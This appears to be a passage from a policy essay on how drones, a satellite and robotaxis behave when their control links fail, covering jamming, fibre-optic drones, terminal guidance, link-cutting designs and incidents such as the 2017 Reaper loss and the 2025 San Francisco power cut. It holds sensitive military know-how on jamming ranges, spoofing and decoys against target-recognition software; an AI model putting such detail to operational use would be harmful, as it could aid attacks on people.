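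Drones controlled over fibre still need a fallback. DroneXL (2026) reports that cables regularly snap on long flights and the crew then loses the drone, sometimes with a heavy payload still attached. Video and commands fail together. Unlike a jammed radio link, which may recover, a broken fibre stays broken, so there is no point in waiting for contact to return. Because breaks are routine, losing contact is also weak evidence that anything else is wrong with the drone.

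A drone that falls when its fibre breaks can't go on to attack anything, although it may explode where it lands. One Ukrainian platoon has added a backup radio for about $60 per drone, and a manufacturer has built ten such drones for testing. The radio also helps when the fibre coils into a loop and blocks the video without breaking. It gives the operator a second way to send a stop command, but an enemy can jam the radio link.

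### Losing the ability to jam a runaway

All these methods usually make it easier for the owner to stop the machine, but they make it harder for everyone else. Police, bystanders and friendly troops from another unit don't have the codes for a drone that is endangering them. They can still stop it with a jammer if its link is weak and it is programmed to land when it loses the signal.

American police relied partly on weak radio links to stop drones during the 2026 World Cup. Police in Kansas City had radio guns that could disrupt a drone's signals and force it to land, according to Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that authorities seized more than 700 unauthorised drones across the tournament, but that total doesn't show how many they jammed. According to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*, jamming is difficult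 over a stadium because the airwaves are full of friendly signals and the drone may not land safely. Some teams instead had a system that reads a drone's control link and lands the drone at a chosen spot. This system also depends on a weak link, and protection against forged commands would probably defeat it.

Belgian forces had less success in November 2025, when they tried to jam a drone reported over the Kleine Brogel air base. A helicopter and police cars chased it but lost it after several kilometres (Silk, 2025, *Belgium*). The defence minister, Theo Francken, first suggested that the jammer had been on the wrong frequency or too far away (Euromaidan Press, *Unidentified drones repeatedly breach airspace over Belgium's F-35 site storing US nukes*). He also said the drone's operators had tested the Belgians' frequencies and switched to frequencies of their own (Newswav, *Major air base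 hit by suspected drone 'spying operation'*). The jamming may therefore have failed because the link was hardened or merely because the drone was too far away.

An FBI official has warned that operators could use 5G or LTE mobile phone networks to fly a drone over an American city from overseas, according to Small Wars Journal. Police who jammed the network to stop the drone might also cut off emergency calls.

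Jammers are useless against fibre-optic drones. The spokeswoman for Ukraine's 93rd Brigade told UNITED24 Media that its soldiers often find spent reels of fibre beside damaged vehicles, including armoured ones that carried jammers. The brigade hangs nets over roads and positions, and usually puts two people with shotguns in each pickup, one watching ahead and one behind. The platoon commander had heard of teams near Sumy who string up electrically heated tungsten threads to break the fibre, but hadn't seen this done. Braszko mentions running out and cutting the cable by hand. Sutea (2026) concludes in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that no single countermeasure works reliably.

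Most of these methods work only if someone is close to the drone or has prepared the ground beforehand, and civilians will rarely meet either condition. In ASIS International's *Critical Infrastructure Sites Need to Be Prepared*, Logan Harris says the fibre parts for converting an ordinary consumer drone cost under $150. Radio detectors can't pick up the converted drone, which leaves microphones and radar. Harris runs a company that sells radar, but the point about radio detection follows from how the drones work. Harris says compact radars have a range of up to 2 km, which a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover in 100 seconds.

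How much outsiders lose when they can't jam a drone depends on what has gone wrong. If its software has failed, jamming may not have stopped it, since the same fault could have disabled its fallback for a lost link. Jamming is most useful when the drone works properly and the danger is the person controlling it, whether a careless hobbyist, an attacker or a hijacker with stolen codes. If the hijacker had also locked out the owner, as Scharre warns could happen, the owner would be no better able to stop the drone than the police. An army could give nearby friendly units their own stop codes, but an enemy would then have more copies to try to capture.

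## Carrying on without the link

Designers can also make a drone less dependent on its link by moving tasks from the operator to onboard software. They have gradually done this with holding a course, working out the drone's position, finding a target and steering into it. Each change leaves less for a jammer to disrupt. It can also leave the operator with fewer chances to intervene, because a drone that doesn't need the operator's signals can carry on when a stop command fails to arrive.

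Carrying on can be a drone's default setting. Operators of the DeltaQuad Evo Tactical, a reconnaissance drone, expect to lose contact when they use its "stealth switch". *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page of the drone's manual, therefore warns that after link loss the drone will by default continue any mission plan it is flying. The same page lists the default response as flying back and landing, with a timeout of 60 seconds. Both statements can be true if the drone returns only when it isn't flying a planned mission, but an operator who read only the list of settings could expect it to return when it would fly on. The manual adds that many local laws require the return setting.

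Silence is normal on a flight like this, so it isn't evidence of a fault. An operator who wants to be able to stop the drone has to arrange that before launch.

### Following the route

People make most of the decisions about a long flight before it starts. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, receives a 15-to-20-page, minute-by-minute plan of the mission, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Such drones usually follow a route of more than 1,000 waypoints around air defences, and their software only keeps them on it.

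While the link works, the operator can change the route or order the drone home. But drones bound for Russia must cross a strip of jammers about 60 km wide along the border, which would take 20 minutes at 180 km/h. If contact doesn't return on the far side, the operator's last chance to abort is before the drone enters the strip. The Lyutyi evidently regains some contact, because an operator steers most of its final approach. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how it does this.

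Small attack drones have a simpler way to cross a jammed area. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the nose. The VGI-9, a targeting system that many of them carry, shows the pilot how strong the signal is compared with the noise. When jamming starts to overwhelm the signal, the pilot steadies the drone and switches on a cruise mode, which holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot cannot call it back during the crossing. If contact never returned, the drone would presumably fly straight on until it hit something or its battery ran out, unless another fallback took over.

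### Navigating without satellites

Jammers often block satellite navigation too, so the drone has to work out its own position. In visual odometry, software estimates the drone's movement from how the camera's view shifts between successive images. Small errors add up, so a drone with an error of 1% of the distance flown would be 500 m out after 50 km. Map matching can correct this drift by comparing the camera's view with satellite and terrain images loaded before launch. Bondar (2026) reports that Russia's V2U attack drone uses a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles to fly low without GPS.

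Onboard navigation can help people stop an autonomous system as well as help the system carry out its mission. A drone programmed to return after losing its link must find its way home, and when satellite navigation is jammed, it can do so only with its own sensors.

A drone that is 500 m from its estimated position may search the wrong street. An operator with a link might notice that the video doesn't match the map, but without one the error may go unnoticed.

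### Search, lock and final approach

In most attacks in Ukraine, the pilot still finds the target by watching the video, sometimes with help from software that can recognise military equipment up to 2 km away. When the software searches alone, people choose the area and the type of target, and the software chooses the object. Bondar reports that the V2U looks for vehicles, infrastructure and human activity using YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition network. If a drone that searches alone has no link, the last chance to abort is at launch, before anyone knows what it will find.

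When a pilot searches for the target, locking on is usually the last decision a person has to make. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of software from NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company. The pilot placed a cursor over a moving car, checked a close-up of it in a small window and selected "pixel lock". The drone then dived at the car by itself. The pilot twice took back control at the last moment and steered the drone away. A person can therefore still abort during the final approach while the link works. The VGI-9 also accepts small corrections from the pilot after lock-on, but only while it has a signal.

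The software that steers the dive may not identify what it is following. Russia's Molniya drones track a moving, high-contrast shape that the operator has marked, without classifying it as a tank or anything else. If an army truck drove into a hospital yard after lock-on, the drone would follow it there.

Early versions of NORDA's software could lock on from 400 m away, and by the summer of 2025 this had increased to 2,000 m. For a drone flying at 100 km/h, the change lengthens the automatic part of the attack from 14 seconds to 72. The longer distance helps the pilot lock on before the drone reaches any jamming, but it also leaves more time for the situation at the target to change. In 72 seconds, a person on foot could walk about 100 m, far enough to reach the target from a nearby building.

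The jammer's range affects how much of the dive the pilot can still interrupt. The portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment have a range of about 200 to 300 m, according to CSIS. Against one of these, the pilot would keep the link for about the first minute and lose it for the last 7 to 11 seconds. The F-15E crew who spared the church in 1999 turned their bomb away three seconds before impact. A drone pilot who acted that late would already have lost the link. A powerful long-range jammer could cut the link for the whole dive, and so could a hill that hides the drone as it descends.

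### Four designs compared

Terminal guidance, as in the NORDA and VGI-9 systems, steers a drone into a target that a person has chosen. Other designs leave more of the mission to software.

| Design | What people choose | What the software chooses | Last good chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | The individual target | The path to the target | Just before lock-on |
| Harpy | An area and a type of target | Which radar to attack | Launch |
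| DARPA's CODE | The mission, which they then supervise through snapshots | How the drones carry it out | Whenever a narrow link gets through |
| Commander's intent (a proposal) | Tasks, search areas and a target list | Which objects match the list | Launch, or when the drone returns to radio range |

Terminal guidance counts as fail-safe in Scharre's sense, because a person approved the target before the link failed. The drone flies without human control for a short time, and it carries one warhead.

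A crew launching a Harpy, a munition that circles while hunting for radars, has a much vaguer decision to make than a crew firing a HARM missile at a particular radar. The HARM crew can consider whether the radar stands among houses, while the Harpy crew can only judge whether attacking radars is acceptable in general across a wide area, as Scharre points out. That judgement may be out of date by the time the Harpy attacks. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire an hour after launch, a Harpy that its crew couldn't recall might break it while working as designed.

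A military can't send a Harpy on a routine patrol, because it can't come back. Scharre is more worried about a reusable drone that attacks on its own, which a military might send to patrol during a crisis. Whether a war started could then in effect depend on the drone's software.

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop teams of drones that could work with very little radio contact. Scharre told Atherton that the limit of 50 kbit/s would in principle allow a snapshot of a military object perhaps every other second. That works out at 12.5 kilobytes a picture. If six drones shared the limit, their supervisor would see a new picture from each one every 12 seconds.

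A supervisor could miss a mistake in such small, infrequent pictures. But any link that can carry the pictures could also carry a stop command, so CODE's approach preserves more control than the others under moderate jamming. Under heavier jamming, its drones would still need a fallback.

The fourth design borrows from the way armies prepare soldiers to lose touch with headquarters. A commander's intent tells them what the operation should achieve and which tasks matter most, so that they can adapt when the original orders no longer fit. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes giving drones a version of it. The example is a search for enemy equipment under jamming:

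1. Before launch, the unit loads the areas to search and a list of targets in order of importance.
2. When a drone loses its link, it switches to these tasks and visits each area in turn, using onboard navigation.
3. If its software recognises something on the list, the drone calculates the object's position.
4. The drone flies back towards the place where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until the link returns. It then reports what it found and receives new orders.

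The last step gives the operator a new chance to redirect or stop the drone, which the other designs don't provide once jamming has cut the link. But the benefit depends on the task. Corbett's drone only looks for targets, and other units attack after they receive its report. If its task were to destroy what it found, people would learn of a mistake only after the attack.

Corbett acknowledges that no single military drone yet combines all the abilities this requires. The analogy is also flawed, because soldiers use a commander's intent to decide when to abandon a task as well as how to complete it. Corbett concentrates on "key tasks" because they are the easiest part of intent to turn into instructions for a machine. A drone that receives only those will keep looking for tanks after their crews have surrendered, unless its instructions include a condition for stopping.

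### Hit rates in Ukraine

Whether terminal guidance is worth the loss of control depends partly on how well it works. In interviews that CSIS published in March 2025, people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although the ranges imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. According to the same study, highly skilled pilots reach 30–50% without autonomous navigation. If they also reached 70–80% with it, their success rate would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high.

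Later figures come mostly from tests and manufacturers. The TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 m of flight. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported in late 2025 that the module's first ten launches all hit their targets. Ten launches are weak evidence, since a module with a true hit rate of 74% would have about a 5% chance of hitting all ten. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports that the makers of a drone carrying the TFL-1 claim it is two to four times more effective.

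None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, and some come from people who sell the modules. The modules also help inexperienced pilots and make moving targets easier to hit, so an overall hit rate doesn't show how much of the gain comes from resisting jamming. A fair test would send drones with and without a module against the same targets through the same jamming.

The definition of a hit is also loose. Operators told CSIS that they expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", which means it will probably strike a tank but not necessarily its weakest point. Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. This is compatible with the other reports if the software is less accurate than a good pilot with a clear picture but more accurate than a pilot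 with no picture.

An attack in 2025 shows how a drone can carry on without its link. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from hitting a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. A Ukrainian crew then sent a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot locked on to the building, and the drone hit the wall despite losing its signal during the dive. The New York Times could not establish whether the strike harmed any Russian soldiers.

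Assessments of the technology have become more favourable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, stressed that AI-guided drones still needed guidance from an operator and generally some communication. By 2026 Trench Art said AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem for Ukraine's drone units, and it had spread from short-range FPV drones to longer-range fixed-wing ones. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. Units would probably not have taken so many if the modules made no difference, though they are also cheap enough to try (The Fourth Law's cost about $50 to $100 each).

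The evidence makes a substantial improvement likely, but its size under jamming is unknown. The figures also don't count attacks on the wrong target, which matter most for controllability. Suppose that pilots lock on to a wrong target in 2 of every 100 attacks. Those 100 attacks would produce an average of 0.3 wrong hits at a hit rate of 15%, and 1.5 at 75%. An army that hits more often needs fewer attacks, so wrong hits need not increase overall. But when a pilot notices a mistake after losing the link, the higher hit rate makes the drone more likely to hit the wrong target.

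### The military case and its critics

If drones stop whenever they lose contact, an enemy can ground the whole force by jamming it. Swope's December 2024 opinion article, *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, argues that better radios will never remove this danger, because each improvement prompts a better jammer and jamming will sometimes succeed. Soldiers who lose touch with their commanders can still fight and win, whereas remotely operated machines don't work without contact.

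The disadvantage is worse if only one side depends on radio. Swope expects that once Russia and China have weapons that can fight without radio, they will be more willing to jam as much of the spectrum as possible. Their own attacks would continue while American drones sat idle.

Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and uses drones to keep its troops out of direct combat. Its own jammers also frequently disrupt these drones, according to the commander of its Unmanned Systems Forces. CSIS reports that one or two drones with autonomous navigation can often do a job that otherwise takes eight or nine. Without such drones, a unit might have to shell the target or send infantry. Either could kill more people, including civilians, than a drone that finishes an attack a pilot has already approved.

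In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for taking people out of the immediate decision. But it concludes that the arguments for autonomy and those against fully autonomous lethal attacks are "built from the same set of facts". When nobody can reach a drone, it has to act alone, and nobody can recall it if it attacks the wrong target.

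ARI adds that software trained on examples can fail without warning in conditions unlike its training, while still reporting high confidence. Such conditions are more likely under jamming, because an enemy who surrounds a position with jammers will often have put decoys and camouflage there too. The software may therefore be least reliable when the operator can't correct it.

ARI is right about the shared facts, but they don't determine how much autonomy to allow. Destroying a tank is worth about the same whether the drone lost its link ten seconds or two hours earlier, but a drone that is out of contact for two hours could do much more damage. Against short-range jammers, terminal guidance therefore provides most of the military benefit for little extra risk. It doesn't help when jamming reaches so far that the pilot can't find a target to lock on to. Swope would let the drone search and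 attack alone in that situation, and ARI's objection fully applies there.

Swope suggests building weapons with two modes, one with a person in the loop and one fully autonomous, and using the autonomous mode only where battlefield conditions make it appropriate. What triggers the switch matters a great deal. If a commander selects the autonomous mode before launch, a person has at least considered the area and who might be in it. If the weapon switches whenever it loses contact, which would make it fail-deadly, an enemy can trigger the switch with a jammer, perhaps over a civilian area.

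### Cutting the link on purpose

If a drone can work without a link, its designers may leave the radio out. That saves weight and gives the enemy no signal to jam, trace or imitate. Russia seems to have made this choice with the V2U during 2025. Bondar reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July still carried modems for mobile phone networks, but those from October and November had none.

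Ukraine may have tried something similar earlier. In mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten drones reportedly cut their own links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them with no human involved in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) attributes the claim to a single Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and reports that Kyiv has not confirmed it. According to the article, such drones may leave no video or operator logs, which makes it hard to check afterwards whether an attack was lawful.

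Missing records also weaken control over the next launch, because a crew that doesn't learn the first munition went wrong has no reason to hold back another.

Scharre disputes the most ambitious claim for cutting the link, that it protects a weapon from hackers. As mentioned earlier, he objects that malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and no operator could then retake control. An attack might therefore become less likely but do far more damage. He calls fully autonomous weapons "a strange choice" for anyone worried about hacking, and expects keeping a link where possible to be less risky on balance.

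A simple calculation shows when that is true. Out of some number of flights, let $f$ be the number that develop a fault and $x$ the number that an attacker hacks through the link. An uncontrolled drone makes $D$ wrong attacks, while an operator with a link can limit a fault to $d$. Assume that a hacker always locks the operator out. Cutting the link prevents $xD$ wrong attacks by hackers but adds $f(D-d)$ from faults that an operator could have stopped. It is therefore worthwhile only if

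$$x > f\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Hacks during maintenance don't appear in the formula because they happen with or without the link. For the drone with ten munitions described earlier, a clear link limited a fault to three wrong attacks. If 10 flights in 10,000 develop a fault, cutting the link reduces total harm only if it prevents more than 7 hacks in 10,000 flights.

Jamming lowers that threshold. If the link works on only a fifth of flights, the operator can stop only a fifth of the faults, and the threshold falls to 1.4 hacks. This assumes the hacker can still get through, as an enemy who controls the jammers might. The threshold also falls for a drone with one warhead if its operator would rarely notice a fault before the drone struck. Cutting the link is therefore easier to justify for a small one-way drone than for a large one with many munitions. Scharre's objection is strongest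 for a large drone whose link usually works.

A drone could also carry a receiver that accepts only a stop command, instead of having a full link or none. Someone who forged the command could end the mission but couldn't choose a new target, unless the receiver had a flaw that let an attacker into the rest of the software.

When a drone without a radio crashes, the enemy may also be able to read its software. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found the object-recognition software unencrypted and readable in the wreck of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Anyone who knows which objects such software is meant to detect can design decoys, and a decoy that works on one drone will probably work on every other drone running the same version. If decoys drew a whole wave of drones towards the wrong place, their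 owner would have no way to turn them around.

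## Incidents in which machines could not be called back, or stopped where they should not

The best-documented runaways happened without enemy interference. Of the seven incidents below, software faults caused two, interference from a friendly drone caused one and a power cut caused one. Two more have no public explanation, and hostile interference is suspected only in the case of the Ukrainian drones over Estonia. Ordinary faults are still relevant to jamming because a machine that has lost contact usually follows the same fallback whatever the cause.

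| Incident | Time without control | What ended it | Hostile interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper drone, Afghanistan, September 2009 | No public figure | A missile, after which the link returned | None reported |
| Galaxy 15 satellite, from April 2010 | 262 days | A flat battery, which reset it | None (firmware fault) |
| Fire Scout helicopter, Maryland, August 2010 | 20 to 30 minutes | A second ground station | None (software fault) |
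| Shadow drone, Arizona, January 2017 | Probably several hours | A crash in Colorado | None reported |
| Reaper drone, classified location, May 2017 | 2 hours 13 minutes | Empty fuel tanks | None (another US drone's transmitter) |
| Ukrainian drones over Estonia, 2026 | Unknown | Six came down, the others left | Suspected, not confirmed |
| Waymo robotaxis, San Francisco, December 2025 | No public figure | Staff and emergency crews moved cars | None (power cut) |

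### A fallback that flew the drone away

On 6 May 2017 the U.S. Air Force lost a Reaper because its fallback worked as designed but followed an old route. A Reaper has two crews. One flies the mission by satellite, and another at the airfield takes over by direct radio for the landing. Each crew loads its own emergency route, which the drone follows if it stops receiving commands. The accident report gives the sequence in GMT:

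1. At 20:03 the airfield crew took control. The pilot tried to send the drone a new emergency route, but the attempt failed and the drone kept the mission crew's route.
2. At 20:05 the pilot switched off the drone's satellite modem, which freed the mission crew for other work. After that, only a command over the airfield's radio could switch it back on.
3. At 20:25 the airfield crew lost the downlink, because another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power. They could still send commands, but they couldn't see what the drone was doing.
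4. About a minute later they stopped transmitting, as their emergency procedures required, so that the drone would follow its emergency route.
5. The drone flew away from the airfield. The old route took it back into the mission area first, and kept its downlink transmitters off until it neared home again.
6. At 22:38 it ran out of fuel and crashed.

The drone cost about $10.3 million, and nobody reported any injuries. The manufacturer found no malfunction in the drone's systems. Crews at the base often switched off the modem early, and mission crews often left old waypoints in the route. Neither habit mattered on a normal flight, but on this one they left the drone with no second link and a route too long for its fuel.

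Handing over to the emergency route when the picture fails makes sense, since a crew that can't see a low-flying drone may steer it into the ground. But it also gave up the half of the link that still worked. The other Reaper's crew confirmed that their drone was on low power 50 seconds after the picture vanished, so a slightly longer wait might have brought it back, but waiting couldn't help once the old route had turned off the transmitters.

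### A fallback that never started

On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The helicopter should have returned to base on its own, but it flew 23 miles north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from the city.

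The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-contact routine, which the software then abandoned. If so, the software responded to one message as if contact had been restored, although no others were getting through. If it had instead restarted its countdown after each message, the helicopter should have turned round a little later.

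An operator who has lost contact will naturally keep sending commands, including stop commands. With a flaw like this one, a command that gets through at the wrong moment could cancel the fallback that would have brought the machine home.

The operators regained control by switching to another ground station and landed the helicopter safely. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) puts the time out of control at 20 minutes, while ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30. While out of control, the helicopter broadcast a lost-contact code to air traffic controllers through its transponder.

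The second ground station, a resilience feature, restored control. The Reaper lost in 2017 also had a second path, through its satellite modem, but the crew had switched the modem off 20 minutes before they needed it. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights and changed the software. By then the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, so a fault that depends on a coincidence of timing can evidently go undetected for many flight hours.

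### Two flights without a public explanation

In 2009, a Reaper drone carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs lost its satellite link to its pilot in the United States and strayed towards Tajikistan. Chivers, Gall and colleagues describe the flight in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, using leaked military records. An Air Force spokesman told Smithsonian magazine, in *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that the order to shoot down the drone came only after "exhausting all options" for regaining control.

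Ending the Reaper's flight required a missile from the fighter, which destroyed the engine. The satellite link then suddenly came back. The controllers could no longer save the drone, but they could steer it, and at 5:30 a.m. they flew it into a remote mountainside. None of these accounts explains why the link returned when it did.

U.S. Air Forces Central said it would convene a board to investigate, but Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that keeps a list of crashes, cites only a press report for this one. The Register says the Reaper failed to follow its safety protocols, which fits a drone heading for a foreign border but doesn't identify the fault. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the drone failed to follow a good emergency route or followed a bad one, as in 2017. Its ability to fly without a link prolonged the problem if it followed a bad route, but was incidental if another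 fault kept it from following a good one.

The other unexplained flight began at Fort Huachuca, an Army base in southern Arizona. Soldiers there lost contact with a Shadow, a 450-pound surveillance drone, during a training flight on 31 January 2017. UAS Vision's *Shadow Lost in Arizona Found up a Tree in Colorado* gives the time as 5:16 p.m. The Army searched widely in Arizona, found nothing and concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby. Army Times reported that a hiker found it on 9 February in a tree in the mountains west of Evergreen, Colorado, with a wing missing.

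The Shadow drone had travelled more than 600 miles. Officials told the Arizona radio station KJZZ (2017) that a Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours. Even over nine hours, 600 miles requires an average speed of about 67 miles an hour, so the drone must have flown for most of the time its fuel allowed. UAS Vision suggests that the jet stream may have helped. The Army promised to investigate, but no finding on the cause appears to be public, and it isn't known whether the drone was following a programmed fallback or had none operating.

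The Army mistakenly took the drone's silence as a sign that it had stopped flying. During the search in Arizona, the drone was probably flying north over people who had not been warned. This did little harm because the drone was a small surveillance model. If a drone is armed, there is much more reason to assume that it is still flying after it goes silent, until someone finds it or its fuel must have run out.

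### A satellite that stopped accepting commands

A runaway drone eventually runs out of fuel, but a solar-powered satellite can keep operating for far longer. On 5 April 2010, Intelsat's communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to its controllers. Its receiver and transmitter kept working as it drifted east from its assigned position, according to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010). It could interfere with the signals of other satellites as it passed them.

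Intelsat sent its Galaxy 15 satellite between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without success. It then tried to force the satellite's transponders to shut down by sending a stronger signal, according to SatNews' *Galaxy 15 ‘Zombiesat’ Gone Wrong* (2010). That failed too. Repeating a command helps when losses are random, but here every repeated command met the same fault. According to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*, an Intelsat vice president later attributed the failure to an apparent firmware problem in the satellite's command and telemetry systems.

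International rules require satellites to have a radio-operated off switch, but it does not work if the equipment that handles commands has failed. Galaxy 15 drifted past SES-1, which relayed weather data to the US National Weather Service, between 4 and 18 December. Its interference briefly interrupted that data on 6 December, according to a briefing that the Secure World Foundation (2011) gave to a United Nations space committee.

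The satellite eventually lost its lock on the Earth, and its solar panels turned away from the Sun. On 23 December the battery ran flat and the command unit reset, as its designers had intended. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* reports that the satellite began accepting commands again shortly afterwards and that engineers put it into safe mode.

The satellite's ability to power itself and keep transmitting without a working connection to its controllers is useful during a short loss of contact, but here it clearly prolonged the problem. The reset that ended the problem was also a resilience feature, but it depended on a loss of power, which the solar panels prevented for almost nine months. A reset after a week or two without contact might have restored control in April, though it would occasionally restart a satellite unnecessarily, for example when a healthy satellite's ground station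 had broken down.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

Hostile interference is a more likely reason that drones have strayed into the Baltic states during Ukraine's attacks on Russia. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 Ukrainian drones that had entered the country's airspace on 12 days, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Six came down in Estonia, including one that hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant on 25 March and one that a Romanian F-16 shot down on 19 May.

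Estonia has much better evidence that the drones came than of why they came. Herem lists as possible causes mistakes in setting the routes, technical errors, and Russian air defences, which could have thrown drones off course through electronic interference or physical damage. Ukraine says it didn't plan routes through Estonia, and nothing in the wreckage has contradicted that. On 11 November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*), and NATO sent up fighters. One of the drones flew over Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia, and Herem had no confirmed explanation for it.

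Spoofing could produce this kind of error without triggering any fallback. If a false satellite signal makes a drone calculate its position as 50 km east of its true position, the drone will fly until the calculated position matches the target, and so arrive 50 km west of it. Many of the attacks are on Russia's Leningrad region, which borders Estonia, so a westward error could easily take a drone into Estonia.

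If that is what happened, the drone's ability to follow a route without an operator would have kept it flying in the wrong direction, but better resistance to spoofing, such as checking its position against images of the ground, would have prevented it from entering Estonia. A drone built to keep flying after it loses its link, but not to detect a false position, is particularly likely to stray because neither an operator nor its own software can correct the error.

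Herem says Ukraine used thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia over the same period. Even if that means only 2,000, fewer than 2% entered Estonia, and most of those left within minutes. On 1 September, a drone heading for the Estonian city of Narva turned back towards Russia before the border, but another crossed into south-eastern Estonia half an hour later (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*).

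A country has few ways to end such a flight over its territory. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and Herem estimates that keeping the country's air defences ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people all year. When a drone briefly entered Latvia on 27 November, the Latvian military launched an interceptor drone. The interceptor returned, but the mission did not establish where the first drone had come from or whether anyone had destroyed it (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

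### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

A machine that stops whenever it is unsure can also do harm, especially if hundreds of others stop at once. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut, but that a backlog of confirmation requests delayed the remote workers' answers.

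In a hypothetical case, ten workers who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Stanford CIS, a Stanford centre that studies law and technology, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have needed to move particular cars first. That is difficult when the system handles each car separately.

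After a public hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars, because Fortune had reported that Waymo operated only hundreds in the city. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

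Waiting for a person's approval is normally one of the safer things a machine can do, but here it was the main cause of the trouble. The harm from a stop depends on where the machine is and how many others have stopped. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, while several hundred can close the streets that ambulances need. The illustrative rule for silent machines treated the damage from stopping, $C$, as fixed for each machine. In a fleet on shared roads, $C$ rises as more machines stop, so following the rule can be sensible for each car but bad for the city.

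Waymo ended the disruption by suspending its service, directing the cars to pull over and park, and then returning them to depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the hearing it had also trained more of its emergency-hotline staff and set up a process for handling the most urgent problems first.

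The software change should prevent many false stops, but partly by relying less on human checks. Waymo says it introduced those checks out of caution when its service was new, and experience may well justify fewer of them. Hiring more remote workers would reduce the delays while keeping the checks. At the hearing, however, Waymo declined to disclose how many cars it had per remote worker or when it would expand its capacity. Outsiders therefore can't judge how the company would cope with a different emergency, such as an earthquake, in which cars might need help with blocked roads as well as failed traffic lights.

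### The missing record for weapons in combat

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an enemy jamming an armed machine while its operator was trying to stop it. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that they are rare, since most would probably not appear in the public record.

Drone Wars UK lists 254 crashes of large military drones between 2009 and 2018, and labels 22 of them as involving a lost link. Only nine of the 22 entries cite an Air Force investigation, and four of those nine give the location as classified. Even an investigation may not find the cause. When a Predator disappeared on 4 September 2017, the U.S. Air Force concluded that its crew had lost the link and failed to restore it "for unknown reasons", a finding that neither suggests jamming nor rules it out. Nobody had found the wreckage by the end of the inquiry.

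A list of crashes also leaves out the failures that matter most for controllability. It would not include a drone that loses contact, bombs the wrong building and flies home. A one-way attack drone explodes whether it hits the right target or the wrong one, and the explosion may destroy the evidence of what its software was doing. Militaries also have a reason to keep such failures secret, because admitting that jamming caused one would tell the enemy that the jamming worked.

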